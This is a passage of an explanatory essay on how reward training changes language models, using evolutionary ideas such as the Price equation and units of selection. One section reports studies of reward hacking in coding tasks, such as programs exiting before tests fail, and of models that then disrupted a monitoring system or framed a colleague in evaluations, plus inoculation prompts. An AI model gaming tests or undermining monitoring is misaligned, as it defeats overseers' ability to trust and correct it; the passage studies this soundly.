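| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model is much more reliable, but with 256 attempts per problem it solves slightly fewer problems than the base model it came from. On most of the other benchmarks, the base model also overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

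Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain that both numbers can be right because of polarization, in which training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Pass@1 is 10%, and with 256 attempts the model will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

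Yue and colleagues also looked at individual problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a similar list of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. Because a model can guess a numerical answer, the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for most of the problems. They also found that the base model was likely to produce the same answers as the trained model, though they checked this on only two problems.

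By contrast, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tried. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, so the variants come from outside. This result fits the idea that RLVR is limited by its supply of good samples.

The loss of range is less general than the headline result suggests. After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than a point on the competition problems and risen from 96.2% to 97.2% on MATH500, an easier set. With two of the six training algorithms tested, pass@256 on the competition problems was a tenth of a point above the base model's score. The losses were clearer after longer training. The data support the claim that these runs added little to the range of problems the base model could solve in 256 attempts, but they do not show that training by reward always narrows that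 range.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what a fall in pass@256 means. If one of a model's eight sampled answers to a problem is right, its success rate on that problem is probably near 1/8, and a model with that rate would fail 256 times in a row only about once in 700 trillion tries. Further training on the problem can hardly improve its pass@256, but it can make the model repeat its most common solution and lose others. Since standard RLVR spends most of its updates on such problems, pass@256 could fall even if the model were learning to solve some new ones.

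To look for new ones, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Their scheme gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 and does not subtract the group average, so failures alone can change the model. Such an update lowers the probability of the mistakes the model has just made and leaves more probability for other answers, including correct solutions it has not yet sampled.

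This is an exception to the idea that reward works only by strengthening successes, but the improvements are modest. Chen and colleagues turned the finding into a training method that concentrates on unsolved problems. With this method, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the 2025 edition of the same contest, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The experiments used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

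Other work from 2026 is divided, partly because it measures different things. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes three goals that a single reward for correctness combines: preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable and discovering new ones. It argues that ordinary RLVR achieves the second, and that discovery needs something extra, such as search, tools or a stronger teacher. Its proposed method works mainly by preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes models' final choice of output but leaves their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This supports the sorting view, though only for one narrow kind of reasoning.

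*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that the effect of training by reward depends on the model's earlier training. When models had first learned from written solutions to the same questions, training by reward improved pass@1 but not pass@k for larger k. Applying it directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The proposed explanation is that a model that has already seen the solutions has little left to discover. But in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with reward-trained models, so a gain at 32 attempts might be a gain in reliability rather than in the ability to discover solutions.

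### When a more reliable step becomes a new ability

Whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets, which makes the results easier to reconcile. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a language model could in principle produce any answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually solve every problem too. A claim that a solution was "already there" is therefore useful only if it specifies how many attempts it would have taken. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training that raises the success rate to one in ten makes a rare solution common, but the problem would probably appear newly solvable on the pass@256 test.

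Wang and colleagues show how this can happen on a larger scale. If a task takes five independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7⁵, or about 17%. No step is new, but the model's overall success rate is about 70 times higher. The effect grows with the number of steps, so with 20 steps the same improvement raises the chance of success from about one in 29 billion to about one in 1,250. In practice, nobody could have found the 20-step solution by sampling the original model, even though it got each step right 30% of the time.

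The researchers tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, including one based on a Rubik's cube and another on the rotors of an Enigma machine. Pretraining was unlikely to have covered these rules. Each training question required one operation, and each test question required two to five. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 training steps. The base models had failed some test questions in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those questions had a success rate of at least one in eight, and the average among that 22.6% was about 60%. The success rate on whole questions also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

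A model can fail all 128 attempts at a question it is able to solve. With a success rate of 0.24%, it would do so about 73% of the time. So some of the questions that Wang and colleagues count as newly solvable may have been solvable before training, though rarely, and Yue and colleagues might have found those solutions with 1,024 attempts. The experiment is stronger evidence about the mechanism. Training had rewarded none of the multi-step solutions, yet they became common because it had rewarded their parts. Training also made models, particularly Llama and Gemma, worse at some single operations they had previously mastered.

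One training run can thus both sort existing behaviours and produce new ones. Reward made individual steps that the model already took more frequent, and it produced some whole solutions that no realistic amount of sampling would have found before training. Evolution can accumulate small changes in a similar way, and philosophers dispute whether selection then explains the origin of a trait or only its spread. A list of what a base language model does in a few hundred attempts is therefore an incomplete guide to what training can bring out, especially on long tasks. The published comparisons do not settle how much more training can bring out, since the largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters and their own training runs lasted a few hundred steps.

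### Planning and acts without a history

In all these cases, the learner samples a behaviour or its parts, reward follows, and the probabilities change. A learner that can predict the results of its actions can also find a behaviour by comparing those predictions. A delivery robot, for example, may have learned a map of a city and learned to value arriving on time. If its usual bridge closes, it can compare the remaining routes on the map and take a street it has never driven down, and so has never been rewarded for using.

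*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on AI alignment, describes a chatbot that works like this. One part, the actor, proposes a reply. A second part, the model, predicts how the user would respond. A third, the critic, has learned from past rewards to estimate how much reward such an outcome brings. If the estimate is high, the chatbot sends the reply, and if it is low, the actor has to propose another. In symbols, the system looks for an act a that gives a high value of

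V(M(s, a))

where s is the present situation, M predicts what the act would lead to, and V is the critic's score for that outcome. The act itself need not resemble anything the chatbot has done before, provided that M can predict its result and V can score it.

Rewards shaped V, but they explain the robot's choice only together with its prediction. Skinner left future food out of his explanation of the pigeon's behaviour because the history of pecking and feeding was enough. The robot has no such history with the new street. It chose the street because it represented the street as leading to its destination. A Skinnerian could answer that past rewards strengthened a general habit of taking routes that look short on the map. That is plausible, but this habit includes a representation of an outcome, which Skinner wanted to do without.

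One could also describe planning as selection before the act. The actor supplies variants, and the critic discards the poor ones. The comparison partly holds, but the critic selects using an estimate of reward, before any reward has arrived. The estimate may be wrong because the critic has learned which features went with reward in familiar cases, and a new act may have those features and still turn out badly. Reward can correct the mistake only after the system has acted, which is too late if the act does lasting harm.

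The chatbot in the essay is a simplified design, and the essay notes that current language models do not have a separate actor, model and critic. They learn to reason towards goals within the text they write, starting from examples of human reasoning. When a language model lists options in its reasoning and compares their likely results, that reasoning is also sampled behaviour, so training can reward it along with the answer. Reward may then strengthen a way of choosing, which can produce different acts in situations that training never included. To predict those acts, one would need to know what results the model expects from each option and which results it favours, as well as which answers earned reward.

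## How rewarding one behaviour changes others

Training a coding assistant on programming tasks may change how it answers medical questions, even if it was never rewarded for a medical answer. The replicator equation cannot represent such a change, because it tracks behaviours that compete in one situation and assumes that each stays the same while its share grows or shrinks. The Price equation, a more general formula from evolutionary biology, adds a term for changes in the variants themselves. The change in the medical answers belongs in that term, but predicting its size requires the network's update rule.

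### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. It describes how the average value of a trait, z, changes from a generation of parents to their offspring. Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues (2023), in *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?*, write it as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here w is a parent's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term, the transmission term, averages the changes between parents and offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

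Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. The covariance between height and number of offspring is 5, and dividing it by the average of two offspring gives a selection effect of +2.5 cm. Suppose also that a dry year makes every offspring 1 cm shorter than its parent. The average height then rises by 1.5 cm, from 15 to 16.5. Counting the offspring directly gives the same average, since there are three of 19 cm for each one of 9 cm.

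The equation follows from the definition of an average, as Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows. Let q be each variant's share before the change and q′ its share afterwards, with z and z′ for its trait. Then

Σ q′z′ − Σ qz = Σ (q′ − q) z + Σ q′ (z′ − z)

The first sum on the right gives the effect of changing the shares with the traits held fixed, and the second gives the effect of changing the traits at the new shares. Substituting q′ = qw/w̄ turns them into the two terms of the Price equation. If every variant keeps its trait, the second sum is zero and only sorting remains, as in the replicator equation.

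The selection term includes any trait that goes along with success, whether or not the trait causes it. Suppose the gene for height sits next to a gene for hairy leaves, so that tall plants are usually hairy. If tall plants leave more offspring, hairiness will spread too, even though it does nothing for the plant. Biologists call this hitchhiking. It requires that the plants already differ in hairiness and that the hairy ones happen to be more successful.

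### The law of effect as a covariance

A lever pull has no offspring, which was the main obstacle to treating learning as selection. Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, get around it by making the animal, not its behaviour, the thing that persists. An animal that survives counts as its own offspring. What it learns is then a difference between "parent" and "offspring", so it falls under the transmission term. They then apply the Price equation a second time, inside the animal, across repeated episodes in the same setting. (Biologists use the same device for groups and their members.)

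A single feeding session has no fitness of its own, so they replace fitness with something that predicts it, such as food. The result is the covariance-based law of effect:

Δz = β Cov(p, z) + δ

In this equation, z is a quantity of behaviour, such as the time spent at a feeding site, and p is the amount of food. β measures how strongly food predicts fitness, and δ covers every other source of change. If a pigeon got more food in the sessions when it stayed longer on the left, then according to the law, selection increases the time it spends there.

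Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, rewrites the selection term, a covariance, as the variance of the behaviour times the fitness the animal can expect to gain per unit of behaviour. The term is therefore zero for an animal that does the same thing in every session, however much food it gets. It is also zero when the animal can gain nothing more by changing its behaviour. In Borgstede's example, an animal divides its time between two patches where food appears at intervals, and selection shifts that division until it brings in the most food.

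### Estimating selection in nine pigeons

Borgstede and Anselme (2024), in *Model-Based Estimates for Operant Selection*, tried to measure the selection part in real data. Nine pigeons foraged on a board with 60 covered holes. The 30 holes in one half each held a grain and the other 30 were empty, with a colour to mark each half. The researchers compared the first and last of four training days. They split each bird's capture rate C, the grains it collected per unit of time, into three factors:

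C = A × V × S

A is the share of time spent in the half with food, V is the number of pecks per unit of time there, and S is the number of grains per peck.

To isolate selection on one factor, they asked what its value would have been on the last day if the capture rate had stayed at its first-day level and the other two factors had taken their last-day values. They attributed the difference between this imagined value and the real one to selection. The averages were:

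| Measure | First day | Last day | Observed change | Selection estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the food half | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 | +0.38 |
| Pecks per unit of time | 0.53 | 0.71 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| Grains per peck | 0.07 | 0.13 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The first row is odd because the method finds strong selection for spending more time near the food, yet the birds spent slightly less. For example, one bird's share of time in the food half fell from 0.83 to 0.76. By the last day it was collecting about 0.80 × 0.13 = 0.104 grains per unit of time spent there, so it could have matched its first-day capture rate of 0.02 with 19% of its time in that half. It spent 76%, and the method counts the difference, 0.57, as selection on time. But the bird needed so little time because it had become faster and more accurate.

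Each estimate in the formula is the rise in capture rate divided by a positive number, so all three must be positive for any bird that collects food faster, whatever the reason. All nine birds collected food faster. Borgstede and Anselme report that the estimates differ significantly from zero, but for time allocation this adds little to the fact that capture rates rose. They warn against adding the estimates together, since each assumes that selection acted on that one behaviour alone. The experiment shows that the birds got better at collecting grain, but it is weak evidence that food made them stay longer where the grain was.

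### From a population to a single network

Frank extends the Price equation to the algorithms that train neural networks. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the trait's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. For many traits at once, the variances and covariances form a matrix M and the slopes a list f, so that selection changes the averages by Mf. Two further terms complete what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

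Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the current slopes, such as momentum, and ξ is noise.

The covariances in the matrix account for hitchhiking, in which a trait changes because it is correlated with another trait that affects success. If only height affects a plant's success, the slope for hairiness is zero, but average hairiness still changes by its covariance with height times the slope for height.

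A network in training has only one set of parameters at a time, so it has no variances. Frank therefore imagines the population converging on its average. The regression slopes then become gradients, and another measure of distance replaces the covariance matrix. Ordinary gradient ascent uses a constant matrix that treats all parameters alike, the natural gradient uses one based on Fisher information, and Newton's method uses the inverse of the curvature at the current point. Frank regards a covariance matrix and a geometric metric as mathematically equivalent.

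M plays the same part in the formula for populations and networks, but in a population it measures how the members differ, and if they don't differ there is no selection. In a network, M comes from the choice of training algorithm and need not measure differences between any existing things. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks on small batches of data, fits Frank's law, but that doesn't show that it sorts variants. Frank himself says the law is not an empirical hypothesis.

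### What an identity can show

Critics of the Price equation object that it fits any change at all. Frank (2012) quotes a complaint by Nowak and Highfield that it can "fool people into believing that they have built a mathematical model". For example, a chatbot might give one answer of 100 words and one of 200 before an update, and two answers of 200 words afterwards, so the average rises by 50. If each old answer counts as the parent of one new answer, the covariance is zero and the whole rise is transmission. If the long answer counts as the parent of both new ones, the covariance is 50 and the whole rise is selection. The equation holds in both cases, so writing an episode of learning in this form cannot show that learning is selection.

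Borgstede and Anselme accept this. They compare their law with Newton's second law, F = ma, which describes no particular system until someone specifies the forces. On this view, the identity defines selection, and the sizes of its terms become informative once a model specifies fitness and descent independently of the outcome. For a trained network, fitness could be the reward each answer received. If the covariance with reward accounts for nearly all the change in a behaviour, training mostly selected among answers the network already gave. A large remainder means that training did something other than select among them.

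That reply is reasonable, but it makes the sizes only as good as the model. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the terms have a causal meaning only under substantive assumptions about what causes what. *The problem with the price equation*, by Matthijs van Veelen, makes the harsher claim that the regression coefficients have no meaningful interpretation in general, and that overlooking this has seriously damaged the study of social evolution. The pigeon example supports this concern, because the choice of comparison made a slight fall in time near the food look like strong selection for more time there.

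The equation is still useful for the coding assistant's medical answers. The assistant gave none during training, so there was no covariance between medical answers and reward, and any change in those answers belongs entirely to the transmission term.

### How one update reaches another situation

A network uses the same weights in many situations, while a table has separate parameters for each. Suppose the learner takes act a in situation s, with advantage A and step size α. The REINFORCE update is then

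Δθ = αA ∇ log π(a | s)

Now consider another act, b, in another situation, t. For a small step, its log-probability changes by the sum, over all parameters, of the change in each parameter times that parameter's effect on the log-probability. This sum is the inner product of Δθ and ∇ log π(b | t). Substituting the update gives

Δ log π(b | t) ≈ αA ∇ log π(a | s) · ∇ log π(b | t)

The inner product is positive if the parameter changes that make a more likely in s also, on balance, make b more likely in t. It is negative if they make b less likely, and zero if the two behaviours depend on separate parameters. The formula does not include the reward b would have earned in t. The effect is symmetrical, since the same update made for b in t would change the log-probability of a in s by the same amount. With the algorithms in Frank's scheme, the matrix M goes between the two gradients, so the choice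 of training algorithm also affects which behaviours change together.

The smallest example has two situations and three parameters. In each situation, the learner performs a certain act with probability

sigmoid(u + v), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Both situations share the parameter u, and each has its own v. All three parameters start at zero, so both probabilities are 0.50. The learner performs the act in the first situation, with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each of u and the first v is one minus the probability, or 0.5, so both parameters rise to 0.5. In the first situation, the sum u + v is now 1 and the probability is 0.73. In the second, where the learner has not acted, the sum is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62.

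The approximate formula gives an inner product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second situation and predicts a probability of 0.64. The small error comes from the large step. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction and the result differ by less than 0.001. If u counted negatively in the second situation, the same reward would have lowered the probability there to 0.38.

Correcting the side effect also changes behaviour in the first situation. Suppose the act is a mistake in the second situation, and the learner performs it there with an advantage of −1. The probability in that situation falls from 0.62 to 0.44, but the update also lowers the shared parameter u, so the probability in the first situation falls from 0.73 to 0.65. Further training in both situations can move the two probabilities further apart by adjusting the separate parameters, but this doesn't correct behaviour in a situation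 that never comes up in training.

Rewards in one situation can thus change behaviour in another without any hitchhiking. The learner in the example had no variants that differed in how they would act in the second situation, so the reward had nothing to select among. A closer parallel in biology is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits.

The right description can depend on what counts as a variant. When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded correct answers under label A, Alice's refusals under label B also became more common. If the variants are answers under label B, this is a transmission effect, because none of those answers was rewarded. If the variants are whole characters, Alice succeeded and her refusals hitchhiked. The second description is informative in this experiment because the researchers had put the characters in the model. In an ordinary model, someone would have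 to show that such packages of behaviour exist.

### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before any test can fail. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks in coding tasks also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. A habit of looking for whatever earns reward might carry over from one task to another in the same way.

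Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained Olmo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models of 20 and 120 billion on programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most settings. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, then left the loopholes out of the instructions. Both Olmo models learned to use the loopholes, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

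The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Most of it appeared in two tests, one about disrupting a monitoring system and one about framing a colleague. After training on the documents and then by reward, the smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. Averaged over all the tests, it misbehaved 12.8% of the time in the first run and 10.0% in the second. To see how much of this came from the hacking, the researchers also trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its counterpart. The comparison was less clear for the smaller one, because its counterpart had also begun to misbehave more. Training on the documents had increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before any training by reward.

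These results support a link between learned hacking and wider misbehaviour in some models, but not a general rule. If the link is real, drift is a poor comparison for it, because drift has no preferred direction. In biology, drift is change caused by luck in which variants leave offspring. Luck may explain part of the gap between 65% and 39%, but not a tendency for models that learned to hack to misbehave more than those that could not.

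A programming contest offers no colleague to frame, so framing a colleague cannot have hitchhiked on the rewarded programs. The simplest description is therefore the shared-parameter effect. Hitchhiking would fit only if the model already contained something like a dishonest character, which produced more of the successful hacks and so was strengthened at the expense of an honest one. Researchers could test for this early in training by checking whether attempts that hack contain more malice or deceit in their reasoning than attempts that don't. If they don't, there was no such difference for reward to select.

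### Inoculation prompting

If the spread depends on shared parameters, it should shrink when training puts less pressure on those parameters to change. In 2025, two teams found a simple way to reduce that pressure, called inoculation prompting. During training, they instruct the model to show the unwanted behaviour, and afterwards they leave the instruction out.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to imitate answers to school mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits into unrelated conversations. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards replied in English but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

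This training rewards a model for matching the whole example, so it favoured the Spanish as directly as the capitals, and the Spanish was not a hitchhiker on them. The training had not favoured Spanish in other conversations, and its appearance there is another effect of shared parameters.

The two-situation example suggests how inoculation could work. Imitating an example uses the same gradient as rewarding it with an advantage of 1. Suppose an instruction has already raised the probability of the act in the first situation to 0.95. The slope is then 0.05, so one update raises u by 0.05 instead of 0.5. The probability in the second situation rises from 0.50 to 0.51 instead of 0.62. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole.

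Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, training models on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on harmless but odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the models misbehave more widely, and the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this in each case. For insecure code, a similarly worded instruction with no mention of the flaw did not help. Tan and colleagues suspect that the examples imply ill intent, which shifts the model away from its usual helpful persona, and that the instruction already accounts for this intent. A shift between personas is close to the extra assumption that hitchhiking requires, but the results do not show that the personas were competing before training. Other instructions could also still bring out the inoculated habits fairly easily.

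*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the explanation more directly. If the instruction works by making the behaviour likely in advance, instructions that bring it out more strongly should inoculate better. In four comparisons, the correlation between the two was 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. In a fifth case, a Qwen model learned from programs rigged to pass only the visible test. None of the instructions had brought out any hacking beforehand, but they still reduced the hacking it learned. The slope cannot have been small there, so something else must contribute. The model may, for example, have tied the hacking to the instruction, as if storing it in the first situation's own v.

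*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the behaviour they described, possibly because the untrained model refuses harmful requests. The method can also be sensitive to wording. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct became much less effective when its first word changed from "Behave" to "Respond".

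Both of the 2025 studies used imitation, not training by reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation also reduced the misbehaviour that followed reward hacking, but Golechha and colleagues did not get a clear result. Golechha's group trained the smaller Olmo model six times, each time with a different instruction. It learned to hack in every run, and soonest when asked to. The highest rates of misbehaviour in the two main tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. Each instruction was used in only one run, so this is not strong evidence against the method. Inoculation might also work differently with reward, because the examples in imitation are fixed, while a model that learns from reward produces its own attempts. Inviting it to hack can therefore produce more hacks for training to reward.

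### Learning from random rewards

Experiments like those in *Spurious Rewards* have produced large gains in language models by assigning rewards at random, even though a reward that carries no information should give selection no basis for favouring one behaviour over another.

The name comes from a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, which *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on the MATH500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same training, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 contest.

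Drift, the obvious comparison, would not reliably add 21 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where each answer earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. After GRPO subtracts the group's average, the advantages are symmetrical around zero. In any one batch, some kinds of answer will be lucky and gain probability, as some families in a small population happen to have more children. But because the average advantage is zero, the shared-parameter formula gives, to a first approximation, an average change of zero for every act in every situation. Drift would therefore scatter repeated runs in different directions.

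A reliable gain needs a consistent push from something other than the reward. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word-piece with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, while one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. This may favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen's maths model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which often leads it to right answers. If that is the explanation, the apt comparison is a bias in transmission, which changes the variants in a consistent direction whether or not they succeed, rather than drift or hitchhiking.

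Others think the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore only make it easier to draw out solutions the model had memorised.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute both accounts. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything directly, though clipping does make the model's outputs less varied. Populations also lose variety under drift, but the researchers attribute this loss to clipping. They find that less variety does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which memorised Qwen solutions cannot explain. However, their proofs treat each context separately,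 so they leave out the effects of shared parameters. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and how researchers measured accuracy.

The experiments differ in models, instructions and clipping, so the cause remains unclear. Many repeated runs on new problems, with and without clipping, would better distinguish drift from a bias caused by clipping. If drift is the cause, changes in the behaviour should scatter around zero in both conditions, whereas a bias from clipping should shift the behaviour in a consistent direction only when clipping is used. Until then, a rise in a behaviour during training is not enough to show that the reward favoured it, even if the rise is large and recurs across runs.

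## What counts as the unit of selection in a trained network

When a coding assistant fixes a bug during training, the training program rewards that attempt and changes billions of parameters, which leaves the policy slightly better at fixing bugs. Someone who says that training selected something could mean the attempt, the parameters, the policy or some part of the network in between. Biologists likewise argued for decades about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, partly because they were using the same words to ask different questions.

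### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

Lewontin's three conditions apply at any scale, so genes, cells, organisms and groups can all satisfy them at once. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and later work that genes are still special because copies of a single gene can last for thousands of generations, while a deer dies and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes. He came to call the things that get copied replicators and the bodies that house them vehicles. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) classes genes, chromosomes and genotypes as replicators and everything from cells to communities as vehicles. It rates the fidelity of inheritance as very high for genes and low for individuals.

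In 1980 the philosopher David Hull objected that Dawkins had given replicators two roles, copying themselves and influencing their own survival by interacting with the environment. Hull kept "replicator" for a thing that passes on its structure in copying. He introduced "interactor" for a thing that interacts as a whole with its environment, so that its success or failure causes some replicators to spread more than others. When wolves catch the slower deer, the deer are the interactors and their genes are the replicators. One thing can be both, as in Spiegelman's test tubes, where the RNA molecules that withstood the inhibitor were also the ones that multiplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* recounts that some philosophers then proposed calling the question about interactors the "levels of selection" debate and keeping "units of selection" for the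 question about replicators.

Elisabeth Lloyd (2024), who wrote that entry, separates four questions biologists may be asking: what interacts, what gets copied, what benefits from selection in the long run, and what has the adaptations, the traits that selection has shaped for some use. The biologist George Williams illustrated the last question with deer. A herd of fast deer moves fast as a group, but speed is an adaptation of the individual deer, not of the herd. Two biologists can agree on all the facts about a case and still name different units because one is looking for the interactor and the other for the replicator.

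### Six candidates and four questions

At least six things in the coding assistant could be the unit of selection. The smallest are a single parameter and a single action, which for a language model means producing one word-piece. The third is an attempt, the whole series of actions that leads to a score. The fourth is a circuit, a group of parameters that together carry out one operation, such as matching an opening bracket to its closing one. The fifth is a disposition, a tendency that shapes behaviour in many situations, such as looking for shortcuts. The sixth is the whole policy.

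The table below applies the four questions to a single network that receives one score for each attempt during training. The answers follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Candidate | Interacts? | Gets copied? | Benefits? | Shows the adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | Only as part of an attempt | No, though its kind recurs | Its kind may become more common | No |
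| Whole attempt | Yes, it earns the score | No, though its kind recurs | Its kind becomes more common | Only as a product of the policy |
| Parameter | No | Persists, slightly changed | No | No |
| Circuit | Only through attempts | Persists with its parameters | May gain influence on the output | In part, like an organ |
| Disposition | Only if attempts differ in it | Persists, if the network has it | May affect behaviour more often | In part |
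| Policy | Not without rival policies | Persists, slightly changed | Its average reward rises | Yes |

The attempt counts as the interactor because differences between attempts drive the update. If one of eight attempts at a problem passes the tests, GRPO raises the probability of that attempt and lowers the probability of the others. The same policy produced all eight, so differences between policies cannot explain why one scored higher, even though an attempt is an event and it is natural to say that the policy deals with the environment. The policy becomes an interactor when developers compare it with other models and keep the best.

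Nothing in the table clearly gets copied. Attempts, like lever pulls, leave no offspring. The parameters are the closest thing to genes, because they carry over to the next update, most of them barely changed. But a gene spreads by having more copies than its rivals. A parameter that rises from 0.30 to 0.31 still exists only once and has displaced no rival, so it is hard to see how it has benefited. Kinds of attempt, such as repairs, benefit most clearly, because they become more frequent.

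The adaptation is in the policy, because the policy can repair unfamiliar bugs after training. A deer that outruns wolves is both the thing that lives or dies and the thing adapted for running. In a network, the attempt has the first role and the policy has the second, so a claim about one needs further evidence before it applies to the other. We can tell from the update rule alone that training favours attempts that pass the tests. To show that training produced a policy adapted to passing tests, we have to try the policy on new problems. To show that training selected a disposition, such as a value or a tendency to take shortcuts, we need evidence that the network has the disposition and that attempts scored higher because of it.

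### The bookkeeping objection

The argument for treating the parameters as the unit of selection is that the update rule changes nothing else directly. Defenders of gene selection similarly argue that selection always acts on genes, because evolutionary change in inherited traits normally shows up as a change in gene frequencies and one can calculate an average fitness for every gene.

Elliott Sober and Lewontin replied in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) that such averages can describe a change accurately without identifying its cause. Their main case is heterozygote advantage, in which individuals with two different versions of a gene do better than individuals with two copies of either. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against the disease, but two copies cause severe anaemia.

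Suppose that 90% of people with two normal genes survive to have children, as do all those with one normal and one sickle gene but only 10% of those with two sickle genes. Let q be the frequency of the sickle gene in the population. If people mate at random, q is also the chance that any given gene has a sickle gene as its partner. The average survival of each gene is then

sickle gene: 0.1q + 1.0(1 − q)

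normal gene: 1.0q + 0.9(1 − q)

| Frequency of the sickle gene | Average survival, sickle gene | Average survival, normal gene |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.991 | 0.901 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.930 |

The sickle gene spreads when it is rare, because it is nearly always paired with a normal gene, and declines when it is common. At 10%, the two genes have equal average survival and their frequencies stop changing, so there appears to be no selection at the level of genes. But in every generation, one in ten people with two normal genes and nine in ten with two sickle genes still die early, so selection is still acting on people with different pairs of genes. Because the sickle gene protects people with one copy and harms people with two, its average survival does not describe an effect it has by itself.

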